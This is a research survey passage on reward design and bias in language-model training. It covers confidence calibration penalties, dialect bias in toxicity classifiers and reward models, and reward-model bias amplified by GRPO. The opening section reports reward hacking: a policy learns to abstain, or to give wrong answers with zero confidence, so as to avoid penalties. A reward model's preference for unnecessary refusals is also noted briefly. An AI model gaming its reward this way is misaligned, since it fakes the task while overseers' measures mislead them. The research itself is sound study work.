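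If the penalty is twice as large, a policy that reports its confidence honestly earns p·(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below one half. On a question the policy would get right 30% of the time, its best honest attempt earns an average of −0.12, while answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence earns zero. Tan and colleagues call this *confidence reward hacking*. They observed it in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model after randomly removing some of the questions' source documents.

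| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness with Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness with doubled penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell by the largest proportion on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. On one set of mathematics problems, it fell to almost zero at every level of difficulty, while on an easier set it hardly changed. With the Brier penalty alone, the policy learned to avoid all loss by giving wrong answers with zero confidence.

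These rewards need a verifier, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that its errors may carry over into the policy's confidence. Suppose the errors are random, with false positive rate a and false negative rate b. If an answer has probability p of being right, the verifier accepts it with probability a + (1 − a − b)·p, and stating that probability as its confidence earns the policy the most reward. For example, if the verifier accepts every right answer and 30% of the wrong ones, a policy that is right half the time maximizes its reward by stating 65% confidence. Random false positives usually only slow the learning of correct answers, but with these rewards they would make the policy overconfident however long it trained.

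An LLM judge could replace the verifier, and its probability that an answer is right would weight the rewards for right and wrong answers. The policy would then maximize its reward by stating the judge's average score for such answers as its confidence. On Agnihotri and Kapoor's hard problems, it would state 28%, although only 17% of the answers were right. Subtracting the group's mean reward would not remove this incentive, because a response that stated 28% would still get a higher reward than the same response stating 17%. Calibrating the judge would therefore matter much more for teaching a policy to state its confidence than it did for teaching it to solve problems.

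## African American English in toxicity classifiers and reward models

A classifier can have a low calibration error and still be too harsh on one group's writing, because the error is an average over everyone whose text it scores. A well-documented case concerns African American English, which has more than 30 million speakers and its own consistent grammar. For example, speakers can use "he be working" to describe a habitual action, and they can negate a clause twice, as in "ain't nobody". Some researchers call the dialect African American Language or African American Vernacular English, and compare it with what they call Standard American, White-aligned, White Mainstream or simply mainstream English.

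### Annotators and the classifiers trained on their labels

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train classifiers. Crowd workers had labeled about 25,000 tweets in the first collection as hate speech, offensive or neither, and about 100,000 in the second as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Neither collection recorded dialect, so Sap and colleagues estimated it with a model built from 60 million geolocated tweets and census data. The estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the "offensive" label in the first collection and 0.35 with the "abusive" label in the second.

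They then trained a classifier on each collection and compared its errors on the two dialects.

| Classifier's result on test tweets | African American English | Mainstream English |
|---|---|---|
| First: wrongly called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| First: wrongly called harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| First: accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Second: wrongly called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Second: wrongly called harmless | 4.2% | 30.5% |
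| Second: accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |

The first classifier was more accurate on African American English even though it flagged nearly half of the inoffensive tweets in that dialect. These errors had little effect on its accuracy because so few of the dialect tweets were inoffensive. The classifier was wrong about only 5.7% of the dialect tweets, so at most 12% of them can have had a label other than "offensive".

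The errors in the table are also measured against the annotators' labels. When an annotator labeled a harmless tweet offensive and the classifier agreed, the classifier's answer is counted as correct, so its real false positive rate could be higher.

Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on two other collections of tweets. On tweets whose dialect they had estimated, the first classifier gave "offensive" an average probability of 38.7% for African American English and 18.5% for mainstream English. On tweets from people who had reported their own race, the averages were 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors. Nobody had labeled these tweets for toxicity, so the comparison assumes that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects, which Sap and colleagues say they did not verify.

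Their last experiment doesn't need that assumption. They asked crowd workers about 1,351 tweets, telling some workers each tweet's likely dialect and asking others to consider the author's likely race. In 42.5% of their judgments, workers without this information said that a tweet in African American English could offend someone. The figure was 33.1% for workers told the dialect and 30.1% for those asked to consider the author's race. The tweets were the same, so their content can't explain the drop. Some workers may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced, but some of the original labels were probably systematic errors.

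### What detoxification did to the dialect

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, traced the bias from labels into a language model. They made GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, less toxic with four methods that all used the same labeled internet comments. One fine-tuned GPT-2 on comments labeled nontoxic. Another, PPLM, used a toxicity classifier to adjust GPT-2's internal activations as it generated text. GeDi combined GPT-2's probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on the comments. The simplest method generated ten outputs and kept the one that PPLM's classifier rated least toxic.

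The researchers measured *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is low when a model predicts a text well. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in mainstream English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perplexity also rose disproportionately on harmless tweets in African American English. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on these tweets as on their mainstream equivalents, and the ratio rose to almost 400 as the researchers strengthened GeDi. Steering that strong leaves a model barely usable on any text, but the gap between the dialects grew with every method as detoxification became stronger.

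Crowd workers then compared the four methods' continuations of 100 tweets, half in each dialect, with the original GPT-2's. All four methods reduced toxicity, but their continuations were less fluent and kept less closely to the topic and style when the tweet was in African American English. Workers preferred GeDi for keeping to the topic only half as often on these tweets as on mainstream ones.

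Xu and colleagues trace the damage to two sources in the labeled data. Annotators who don't know the dialect mislabel harmless text as toxic, as in the 2019 experiment. Many toxic comments also target minority groups, so words associated with those groups are common in toxic text even if every label is right. In both cases, features of the dialect predict the toxic label, and a classifier that uses them will steer a model away from the dialect.

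A filter on training data can do harm earlier, by disproportionately removing African American English before a model is trained. A filter with the error rates of Sap and colleagues' first classifier would keep 53.7% of harmless text in African American English and 91.0% of harmless mainstream text. This would cut the dialect's share of a mostly mainstream collection by about 41%. In C4, a large collection of web pages, the share would fall from only 0.07% to 0.04%.

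In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), DeepMind trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4 after filtering out documents that scored high on Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier. A model trained without the filter had a loss of 5.53 on tweets in African American English and 4.77 on mainstream ones. Filtering raised both losses, but raised the loss on African American English more, so the classifier's bias carried over to the trained model.

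Human ratings of the model's own writing showed a different pattern. Both people and Perspective judged the model's continuations of tweets in each dialect.

| Toxicity of continuations | African American English prompts | Mainstream prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, unfiltered model | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Perspective, filtered model | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Human raters, unfiltered model | 0.11 | 0.10 |
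| Human raters, filtered model | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The two scales differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The gap between the dialects was clear in Perspective's scores but almost absent from the human ratings. With 100 samples per setting, the human ratings can't rule out a small gap, but bias in Perspective probably caused much of the gap in its scores.

A bias can also have little effect on a model's loss. If a model discards some of its drafts but accepts a text of n tokens with probability at least ε, its loss per token on that text rises by at most −ln(ε)/n. Suppose it rejects 99% of drafts in African American English and accepts everything else. On a 50-token tweet in the dialect, the loss per token rises by at most ln(100)/50, or about 0.09. A researcher could easily overlook that increase, even though the model would almost never write in the dialect.

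### Perspective API as filter and yardstick

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched the toxicity classifier Perspective in 2017. It was free and easy to use, and it became the standard measure of toxicity, handling 500 million requests a day at its peak. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for testing other classifiers, 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data. The other 18 were critiques. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will remain in service until December 31, 2026, and the company won't help users move to a replacement. Jigsaw says demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen.

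Sap and colleagues illustrated the dialect problem with pairs of sentences that speakers of African American English consider equally harmless. For example, Jigsaw's Perspective classifier gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%. Hartmann and colleagues argue that outsiders can measure such disparities but can't explain them. Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were, so outsiders can't tell whether the bias came from the annotators, their instructions or the text they saw.

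The scores also changed over time, because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to nontoxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labeled toxic by 49%. Rescoring the outputs of the 37 language models in one popular benchmark changed the models' ranking.

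The scores weren't calibrated to ordinary text either, because Jigsaw normalized them against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose a comment scoring 0.8 had an 80% chance of being toxic in that dataset, or odds of 4 to 1. On a forum where only 5% of comments are toxic, the same score would give odds of 4 × 5/95, or a 17% chance. Yet many studies treated every text scoring above a fixed threshold, such as 0.7, as toxic.

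The sharpest criticism is of developers who used Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the resulting model. If Perspective misclassifies a dialect as toxic, the filter removes that dialect from the training data, the model produces less of it, and Perspective then gives the model a better score, so the error looks like an improvement. The DeepMind researchers noticed the problem only because they also paid people to rate the text.

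Hartmann and colleagues ran no new experiments on dialect. They point out that Jigsaw published more about the faults of its tool, Perspective, than its competitors did about theirs, so the amount of criticism doesn't show that Perspective was worse. They have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, which will let researchers compare a successor with it after the shutdown. They don't think an adequate successor exists. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data, and OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name that users call.

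### Reward models

Reward models also learn from people's judgments, and annotators who misread a dialect may mark down helpful answers written in it. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and used grammar and spelling rules to translate the prompts and responses into African American English. They also used 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly tweets in the dialect matched with mainstream English versions.

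| Test | Text | Result for the 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking the preferred response first | Machine-translated | All less accurate on the dialect, by 1 to 7 points |
| Scoring two versions of one text | Machine-translated | All favor mainstream English (0.44 to 1.03) |
| Scoring two versions of one text | Human-written | 6 favor mainstream English, 9 the dialect, 2 neither (−0.65 to 0.34) |
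| Scoring replies to a prompt in the dialect | Machine-translated | All favor a mainstream reply (0.34 to 0.85) |

The numbers in parentheses are effect sizes, which divide the average difference in score by its spread. Positive values favor mainstream English.

The reward models' accuracy fell by 4 points on average on African American English, from about 78% to 74%, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. Some of the extra errors favored answers to questions that should have been refused, and others favored unnecessary refusals. For the question "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model preferred a refusal, but for "What my partner iPhone PIN?" it preferred the answer "1234". When a question about euthanizing a sick dog was in mainstream English, another model preferred a sympathetic reply, but it preferred a refusal when the replies were in African American English.

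The strong preference for mainstream English appears only in machine-translated text. When people wrote both versions, more models favored the dialect than favored mainstream English. Mire and colleagues suspect that the human-written texts were too unlike a reward model's usual input, since they were mostly tweets and had no prompt. The translations may also contribute to the difference. In an earlier study, speakers of the dialect rated text with the spelling rules only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, and a reward model might score odd spelling lower in any dialect. On another measure, nine models scored human-written texts lower the more strongly they resembled the dialect. But that measure compares different texts, so their topics may explain part of the result.

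Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found that reward models did not consistently favor either dialect. Yang gave ten models reasoning problems in mainstream English and African American English, each with the same correct answer, and compared the scores. The mainstream score minus the African American English score averaged +0.43 for algorithms, +0.04 for mathematics, −0.08 for logic and −0.14 for planning. Every model favored mainstream English on some tasks and African American English on others, and the effects were small.

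Even a large difference of this kind should have little effect on a policy. Yang changed the dialect of the prompt and kept the answer the same, which tests whether a model scores every response lower when the user writes in African American English. That penalty applies to all responses to the same prompt, so it cancels out in training. Mire and colleagues' comparisons of different responses to the same prompt matter more.

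Yang also varied the response, having the models score single words, or pieces of words, as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Those found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored 0.55 points higher on average than those found only in mainstream texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". Yang concludes that reward models don't penalize dialect words as such and that any penalty comes from context. The result is some evidence that the models don't simply penalize a fixed list of dialect words, but the two groups of words also differ in meaning. A word like "Calculate" may score low because it is an odd answer to the question in any dialect.

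### Dialect or unusual spelling?

A classifier that flags text in African American English might react the same way to any unfamiliar text, including text with typos. Kim, Choi and Kim (*Not Safe for All*, 2026) controlled for this in an audit of filters that screen prompts for image generators. They had GPT-5.4 translate 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts from mainstream English into five dialects. They also added random typos to the original prompts until each prompt's embedding, a numerical representation of its meaning, had changed about as much as it had in translation.

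| Share of prompts flagged | Mainstream | With typos | African American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T, harmless | 15.6% | 15.6% | 32.4% |
| NSFW-T, harmful | 71.6% | 67.9% | 88.1% |
| LatentGuard, harmless | 3.8% | 6.9% | 8.1% |
| LatentGuard, harmful | 37.3% | 33.6% | 52.4% |
| OpenAI moderation, harmless | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI moderation, harmful | 30.0% | 28.9% | 26.9% |

NSFW-T, a small open-source filter, flagged twice as many harmless prompts when they were written in African American English, and typos had no such effect. For LatentGuard, typos alone produced most of the increase in false positives. OpenAI's service instead caught slightly fewer harmful prompts in the dialect, and typos accounted for about a third of that decrease.

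LatentGuard caught more of the harmful prompts in African American English, which is an improvement, although Kim and colleagues say that it "over-flags" them. NSFW-T flagged more of both the harmful and the harmless prompts in that dialect, by about the same amount. Its Youden's index, the share of harmful prompts flagged minus the share of harmless prompts flagged, was 0.56 in both dialects. NSFW-T separated harmful from harmless prompts equally well in each dialect, but it gave higher scores to all prompts in African American English, so using the same threshold for both was too strict for that dialect.

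The results with typos rule out a reaction to misspelling in general, but they don't separate the effect of dialect from that of slang, because the translations also changed the tone. For example, GPT-5.4 turned a boy's "dynamic jump trick" into "a sick jump trick and stuff", and NSFW-T's score rose from 0.05 to 0.92. Kim and colleagues did not have native speakers check the prompts. NSFW-T's response also varied widely across other dialects. Its false positive rate was 28 points higher for Chicano English and 8 points lower for Jamaican English.

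Kim and colleagues nearly eliminated the gap by including a small share of dialect prompts in the training data. When they trained the same kind of small filter on mainstream prompts alone, its false positive rates on the dialects differed from the mainstream rate by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When 1% of the training prompts were in the dialects, the difference was about 0.1 points. However, the test was easy, since these filters classified nearly every prompt correctly. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, and GPT-5.4 had translated both the training and test prompts. A filter may need more examples to handle dialect as people actually write it.

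### When groups have different test items

Another weakness of Sap and colleagues' first comparison is that the tweets in African American English and the tweets in mainstream English were about different things. A classifier can have unequal error rates merely because one group's test items are harder.

Suppose a filter wrongly flags 5% of ordinary harmless sentences and 50% of harmless sentences in which people use a slur about themselves in a friendly way, and these rates are the same for every group. If the second kind makes up a tenth of one group's harmless test sentences and none of another's, the filter's false positive rate will be 9.5% for the first group and 5% for the second. The whole gap comes from the different mix of sentences in the two groups' test sets.

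Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, measured how much this matters when a text names a group. They used HateCheck, a test suite with 421 sentence templates that are identical for seven groups, such as women, Muslims and Black people. For each template, they took the error on one group's version and subtracted the average error on the other six. A group's *excess error* is the average of these differences, and variation between templates can't affect it.

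One of the four language models tested, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On identical templates, the excess fell to 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Eight of the 13 false positives contained reclaimed slurs, which the test suite includes only for some groups. Two models missed hateful statements about women more often than identically worded statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points, so wording does not explain these gaps.

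Wang and Song did not test dialect, but their objection applies to any gap in false positive rates between groups whose texts differ, including the 2019 gap between 46.3% and 9.0%. It doesn't apply to the experiment in which annotators judged the same tweets with and without information about the author, or to the comparisons of sentence pairs with the same meaning, so those results are stronger evidence even though their gaps are smaller.

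Controlling for test items can also remove differences that matter. Some people use reclaimed words in everyday speech, and a filter that flags those words blocks more of their harmless messages. Identical templates show whether the filter reacts to the group itself, while the raw flag rate on a representative sample of the group's writing shows how often the filter interferes with it.

### Has the bias of a reward model reached a policy?

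No published experiment seems to have trained a policy on a reward model with a known dialect bias and then checked the policy for that bias. Mire and colleagues did not train a policy. *The Dialect Tax* states that biases in the reward model propagate into the policy, but Yang did not train any models either.

A consistent penalty on dialect responses would probably affect the trained policy. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the reward model scores the one in African American English 0.2 points lower. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the dialect by e^(−2), or 0.14. A policy that had answered in the dialect 10% of the time would then do so 1.5% of the time. But results on human-written text are mixed, so it is unclear whether typical reward models apply such a penalty to natural dialect.

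The lower accuracy could also make the policy's answers to prompts in the dialect worse. If the reward model's errors were random, a fall in accuracy from 78% to 74% would shrink the average training signal on those prompts by about 14%, because 1 − 2e, where e is the error rate, falls from 0.56 to 0.48. But a reward model repeats its errors, so the policy could also learn specific bad answers, such as inventing a PIN.

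The closest experiments each differ from the missing one in an important way. DeepMind filtered a model's training data, and Xu and colleagues steered or fine-tuned GPT-2 without reinforcement learning. *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) used reinforcement learning with a toxicity classifier designed to be less biased about social identities. The policy became less toxic on prompts about those identities, but the work concerned groups named in the text rather than dialect. *DiaLLM* (2026) rewards dialect features to train a policy toward a dialect.

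Existing policy models favor mainstream English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six open models the first part of real tweets in African American English and tested whether they preferred a continuation in the dialect or one in mainstream English. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Across the whole test, all six leaned toward mainstream continuations, even after text in the dialect.

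Either a biased reward model or pretraining could have caused this. Yang found that nine base models with no preference training all had a higher loss on problems in African American English, by 0.56 on average. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained on human feedback described African Americans positively when a prompt named them, but still made negative associations with the dialect. Training on feedback may have left a bias from pretraining in place.

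A policy that answers in mainstream English isn't necessarily making a mistake, either. In a study that Mire and colleagues cite, speakers of African American English considered a chatbot less trustworthy if it used the dialect than if it used mainstream English. Other research has found that Black users want to choose when a model uses the dialect and find it hurtful when a model corrects their use of it. It is much easier to call it an error when a policy gives worse answers to questions in the dialect.

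A direct test would be to train two policies from the same starting model, one with an ordinary reward model and one with the same reward model after correcting its dialect errors. Speakers of African American English would write the prompts and judge separately whether each policy understood the question and whether they liked how it answered.

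## Race and gender in the prompt: a gap that training widened

For race and gender, unlike dialect, researchers have traced a bias from a reward model into a policy. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, used reinforcement learning to make a model more helpful. Before training, the model answered different groups in nearly the same way. Training made it more helpful, but also made its answers depend more on the race or gender mentioned in the prompt.

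### The prompts and the starting model

The experiment used counterfactual pairs of prompts. In one pair, a white person and a Black person ask how to reach a long-term savings goal, and the prompts are otherwise identical. A language model, Kimi K2.5, used material from four public datasets to write 1,636 pairs that compare Black and white people and 946 that compare women and men. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, labeled each pair by whether race or gender should affect the answer.

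| Label | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant (it should not) | 1,737 | Cooking instructions |
| Dependent (it should) | 379 | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic (either is acceptable) | 466 | Advice before a blind date |

The main experiment used only the invariant pairs. The answers to the two prompts in such a pair may use different names and pronouns, but they should give the same advice, with the same tone and level of detail, and assume the reader is equally able. The researchers call this *counterfactual invariance*.

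They made the starting model by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 prompts from conversations that never refer to a person. The pretraining data included text about race and gender, but the fine-tuning data had no examples of answering one group differently from another. They then trained the model for 1,000 steps with GRPO, using 16 responses per prompt and rewards from Skywork-Reward-V2, a public eight-billion-parameter reward model. The KL coefficient was only 0.001, so the policy could move far from the starting model.

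### A constant that cancels and a bonus that doesn't

Demir and colleagues also tested the reward model by itself. They sampled responses from the starting model, kept those that contained no words for race or gender, and scored each one under both prompts in its pair, so any difference in score had to come from the prompt. The score was higher under the white prompt in 69.0% of comparisons and higher under the male prompt in 73.8%.

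| Average extra reward under the white or male prompt | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 0.243 | 0.236 |
| Responses written for the white or male prompt | 0.331 | 0.379 |
| Responses written for the Black or female prompt | 0.153 | 0.088 |

Let c be the extra reward that any response gets under the white prompt, and b the bonus that a response gets under the prompt it was written for. A response written for the white prompt gains c + b when it moves from the Black prompt to the white one. A response written for the Black prompt gains only c − b, because it loses its bonus. For race, c + b = 0.331 and c − b = 0.153, so c is about 0.24 and b about 0.09. For gender, c is about 0.23 and b about 0.15.

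The constant raises all 16 rewards for a prompt equally, so GRPO cancels it out. It would still matter if a developer picked fine-tuning examples by absolute score, because the same answer could pass the threshold for a white user and fail it for a Black user.

The bonus, by contrast, must come from something in the text, such as the choice of examples or the tone, because the reward model has no information about which prompt produced a response. Some of the 16 responses will have more of this than others, and GRPO will make those responses more likely. If all 16 had it equally, the bonus would cancel too, so the average of 0.09 shows that the reward model favors tailored answers but not how strongly this affects training. A small preference could have a large effect, because the researchers used the version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

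### What training changed

Ordinary GRPO raised the reward on held-out prompts that mentioned no one's race or gender, but three other measures got worse. On DiscrimEval, which asks for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan, the difference between groups in the log-odds of "yes" grew. On Difference Awareness, which tests whether a model can tell when a question calls for equal treatment, accuracy fell on the questions that did call for it. Scores from three LLM judges also fell on all four qualities they rated in the policy's written answers: the same substance for either group, the same assumed ability, a neutral tone, and no unrequested comments about the group.

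The trained policy's answers changed with the race or gender in the prompt. When asked how to help a white grandmother find a Medicare plan, it described how to approach the task. For a Black grandmother, its answer called for "culturally competent, patient-centered support" and warned of disparities in care. When asked for an assignment on political data, it justified its choice for a male student as preparation for technical careers and for a female student as a chance to show creativity.

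Another benchmark, BBQ, tests for stereotypes with multiple-choice questions. Every trained policy, including the one from ordinary GRPO, did better on it than the starting model. A developer who ran only BBQ would have concluded that training had reduced bias.

Some evidence suggests that the reward model's bonus caused the change. After training, the reward model gave clearly higher scores to answers written for the group in the prompt than to answers written for the other group, as one would expect if the policy had learned to earn the bonus. But the policy might have begun to tailor its answers for some other reason as it learned to write fuller ones. A stricter test would remove the words for race and gender from the prompt before scoring, so that the reward model couldn't favor answers tailored to them. None of the five main training conditions did this.

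### Four remedies

The other four conditions each added a comparison between the two prompts in a pair, which ordinary GRPO never makes.

*Response Matching* penalizes differences between the next-word probabilities that the policy gives under the two prompts at each point in a response. This worked well on benchmarks where the answer is a single choice, but much less well for long answers. In those, the policy inserted short phrases about the group into otherwise similar text, and the two answers became less alike as they went on.

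*Reward Symmetrization* compares rewards instead. It uses fixed rules to swap words such as "she" and "he" in a response, scores the original under its own prompt and the swapped version under the other prompt, and trains on the average. A response that scores well for only one group loses some reward, but the average doesn't measure the gap between the two rewards. Rewards of 10 and 2 have a higher average than rewards of 5 and 5. Policies trained this way added whole paragraphs about race or gender, perhaps because these scored well under both prompts. One policy gave a man a neutral comparison of fixed-rate and variable-rate mortgages, but told a woman that women often prefer fixed rates.

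*Reward Expectation Matching* penalizes the squared gap between the average rewards for the two prompts. This lowers the reward for the group with the higher average and raises it for the other, so the method can close a gap partly by making one group's answers worse. The reward model also adds a constant difference between the two prompts. If the policy gave a white user and a Black user identical answers, their average rewards would still differ by about 0.24, and the method would still penalize that difference.

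*Transformed Reward Expectation Matching* avoids this by comparing answers only under the same prompt. Under the female prompt, it compares the answers written for women with the answers written for men, after swapping the gendered words. It then does the same under the male prompt. The constant raises both sides of each comparison equally, so it cancels.

The formula also explains why this method can reduce tailoring without penalizing good answers. Suppose the answers written for each group lead by the same gap g under that group's prompt. The method then adds this correction to each response's reward:

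α · g · [(r_other − average r_other) − (r_own − average r_own)]

Here r_own is the response's reward under its own prompt, r_other is the reward of the swapped version under the other prompt, and α sets the strength of the correction. A response that is 2 points above average under both prompts loses nothing. With α = 0.1 and g = 1, a response that is 3 points above average under its own prompt but only 1 point above under the other loses 0.2 points.

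This method earned the highest scores from the judges, and its reward on the held-out prompts was close to that of ordinary GRPO. The remaining faults in its outputs were mostly unnecessary comments and disclaimers.

### Why none of them restored the starting model's invariance

All four remedies slowed the growth of the bias, but none prevented it. The correction above is proportional to the gap, so it shrinks as the gap closes, while GRPO keeps rewarding tailored answers. Suppose a tailored phrase adds t points to the reward under its own prompt and nothing under the other. GRPO divides by the standard deviation σ, so the phrase adds t/σ to the training reward, and the correction subtracts α·g·t, where g is the gap. The phrase lowers the net reward only when g is larger than 1/(α·σ), which is 2 when α = 0.1 and σ = 5.

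The measured gaps fit this explanation. For responses without words for race or gender, the lead of a group's own answers, averaged over the two prompts, equals the bonus b, so it started at about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. After training with the best remedy, the lead was between 0.41 and 0.97, depending on the group. The comparison is rough because the later figures include responses that mention race or gender, but the lead seems to have grown severalfold.

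Doubling α to 0.2 strengthened the correction and reduced the DiscrimEval gap further, but it also lowered the reward, the accuracy on Difference Awareness and the judges' scores.

Equal rewards also don't guarantee that men and women get similar answers. If the reward model gives the same score to a warm answer and a direct list of steps, a policy could write the warm answer for women and the list for men, with no gap in reward for the method to correct.

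Demir and colleagues also trained on a mixture that included dependent pairs and prompts with no demographic information, and applied a remedy only to the invariant pairs. By the judges' ratings, the remedies preserved the quality of answers where race or gender mattered, while ordinary GRPO lowered it. But the DiscrimEval gap grew as much with the remedies as with ordinary GRPO. The best remedy from the main experiment also did worse than ordinary GRPO on Difference Awareness questions that call for different treatment.

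### Judges, labels and a single small model

The experiment used only one policy model, with four billion parameters, and one reward model. The starting model was also unusual. It was nearly invariant partly because its fine-tuning data contained no people, and the researchers describe it as unhelpful. An ordinary assistant might start with a larger gap, which reinforcement learning could then widen less or even narrow.

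The judges could also easily miss a contrast between two answers that both seem reasonable, because each judge read only one answer and estimated how it would change for the other group. The assignments for male and female students scored 86 out of 100 despite their different reasons. All three judges gave the same score in 81.0% of ratings on invariant pairs, but most of these scores were near the top of the scale, and agreement beyond chance was only fair (a weighted kappa of 0.26, where 1 is perfect). Averaging over many answers reduces random disagreement but doesn't reduce bias that the judges share.

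People will also disagree about the labels. One of the invariant pairs is a question about which Disneyland rides a ten-year-old girl or boy would enjoy, but a parent who mentions the child's gender may want the answer to take it into account. Some people helping a Black grandmother would welcome a warning about unequal care, though the judges' instructions treat such a warning as a fault. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that the labels involve contestable value judgments, and plan to release the prompt pairs without their scoring instructions.

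### Demographic bias in other reward models

Skywork's sensitivity to race and gender isn't unusual, but the direction of such biases varies. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on public preference data and added short statements to the start of responses. A model trained on legal advice from Reddit preferred a response that began "I am a woman" to the same response without those words 98.8% of the time. Adding the statement to only the worse response in each pair cut the model's accuracy by 18 percentage points, so the preference was often strong enough to outweigh quality. GRPO would not cancel this effect because the words are part of the response, although a policy's responses would rarely call for them.

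Reward models trained on Reddit data favored "woman" over "man" and usually "black" over "white", while those trained on Anthropic's data tended to favor "white" over "black". The underlying language models started with different preferences, but these converged after training on the same kind of Reddit data, which suggests that most of the bias came from the data. Kumar and colleagues greatly reduced the statements' effect on accuracy by adding copies of the training pairs with random statements attached, so that the statements no longer predicted the label.

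Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, concluded from a test of eight reward models that better reward models are also fairer. They compared average scores for 2,000 paper abstracts from each of eight academic fields, which stood in for occupational groups. Every model scored some fields higher than others, and the two models that ranked highest on a general benchmark had the smallest gaps relative to their average reward. But each abstract answered a different prompt, so much of the difference between fields may come from per-prompt constants in the rewards, which GRPO cancels. The relative gap is also a poor measure of fairness, because adding 10 to every reward would change it without changing any preference.

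Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested the idea more directly by checking whether reward models score a stereotypical sentence above one that contradicts the stereotype. Across 24 models, those with higher benchmark scores tended to avoid racial stereotypes more (a rank correlation of 0.56) and religious ones too (0.52), but not gender stereotypes (−0.37). They also examined five leading models more closely. These favored the sentence that contradicted the stereotype for race and religion but the stereotypical one for gender and occupation, so averaging across the categories can make a biased model look neutral.

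Reward models can also match some groups' opinions better than others'. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the rewards seven models gave to answers in American opinion surveys with the answers different groups had chosen. Some models matched people's opinions much better than others overall, but they matched largely the same groups best, especially Southerners with less formal education. Prompting a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group made little difference.

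None of these four studies trained a policy, and a finished assistant can have the opposite bias from a reward model. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested six released models on three tasks. All 22 gender biases it detected favored female candidates, and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favored minority groups. The paper suggests that safety training may have overcorrected, but has no direct evidence for this. Whatever the cause, Skywork's constant preference for white and male prompts doesn't predict that a policy will favor white men.

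### Building fairness into the reward

A developer can constrain the reward model instead of correcting the policy's training. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss when the reward model's preferences differ too much between groups. In one version, the average probability the model gives the human-preferred response must be about the same for every group. Training raises the penalty as long as the difference exceeds the allowed amount.

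They also derive a limit on how unfair the policy can become:

unfairness(π) ≤ unfairness(π_ref) + √(2 · KL(π ‖ π_ref))

This bound holds for any reward, fair or not, because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't change much. It is also weak. If unfairness is a difference between two probabilities, it can't exceed 1, and the square root reaches 1 at a KL divergence of 0.5, well below the 1.84 of best-of-16 selection.

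According to a second theorem, a constrained reward model produces a policy at least as fair as an unconstrained one, apart from a small error. The proof assumes that smaller differences between groups in the reward model always lead to smaller differences in the policy. Yet a reward model could favor the human-preferred response with an average probability of 75% for both women and men, while rewarding warmth for women and detail for men. Such a model would satisfy the constraint and still train the policy to answer women and men differently.

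Choi and colleagues used the constrained reward model to choose among the possible answers to ambiguous BBQ questions. This reduced the bias score from 14.7 for the original language model, a small Gemma model, to 6.8, with almost no change in accuracy. They did not train one policy on a constrained reward and another on an unconstrained one, so the theorem about policies remains largely untested.

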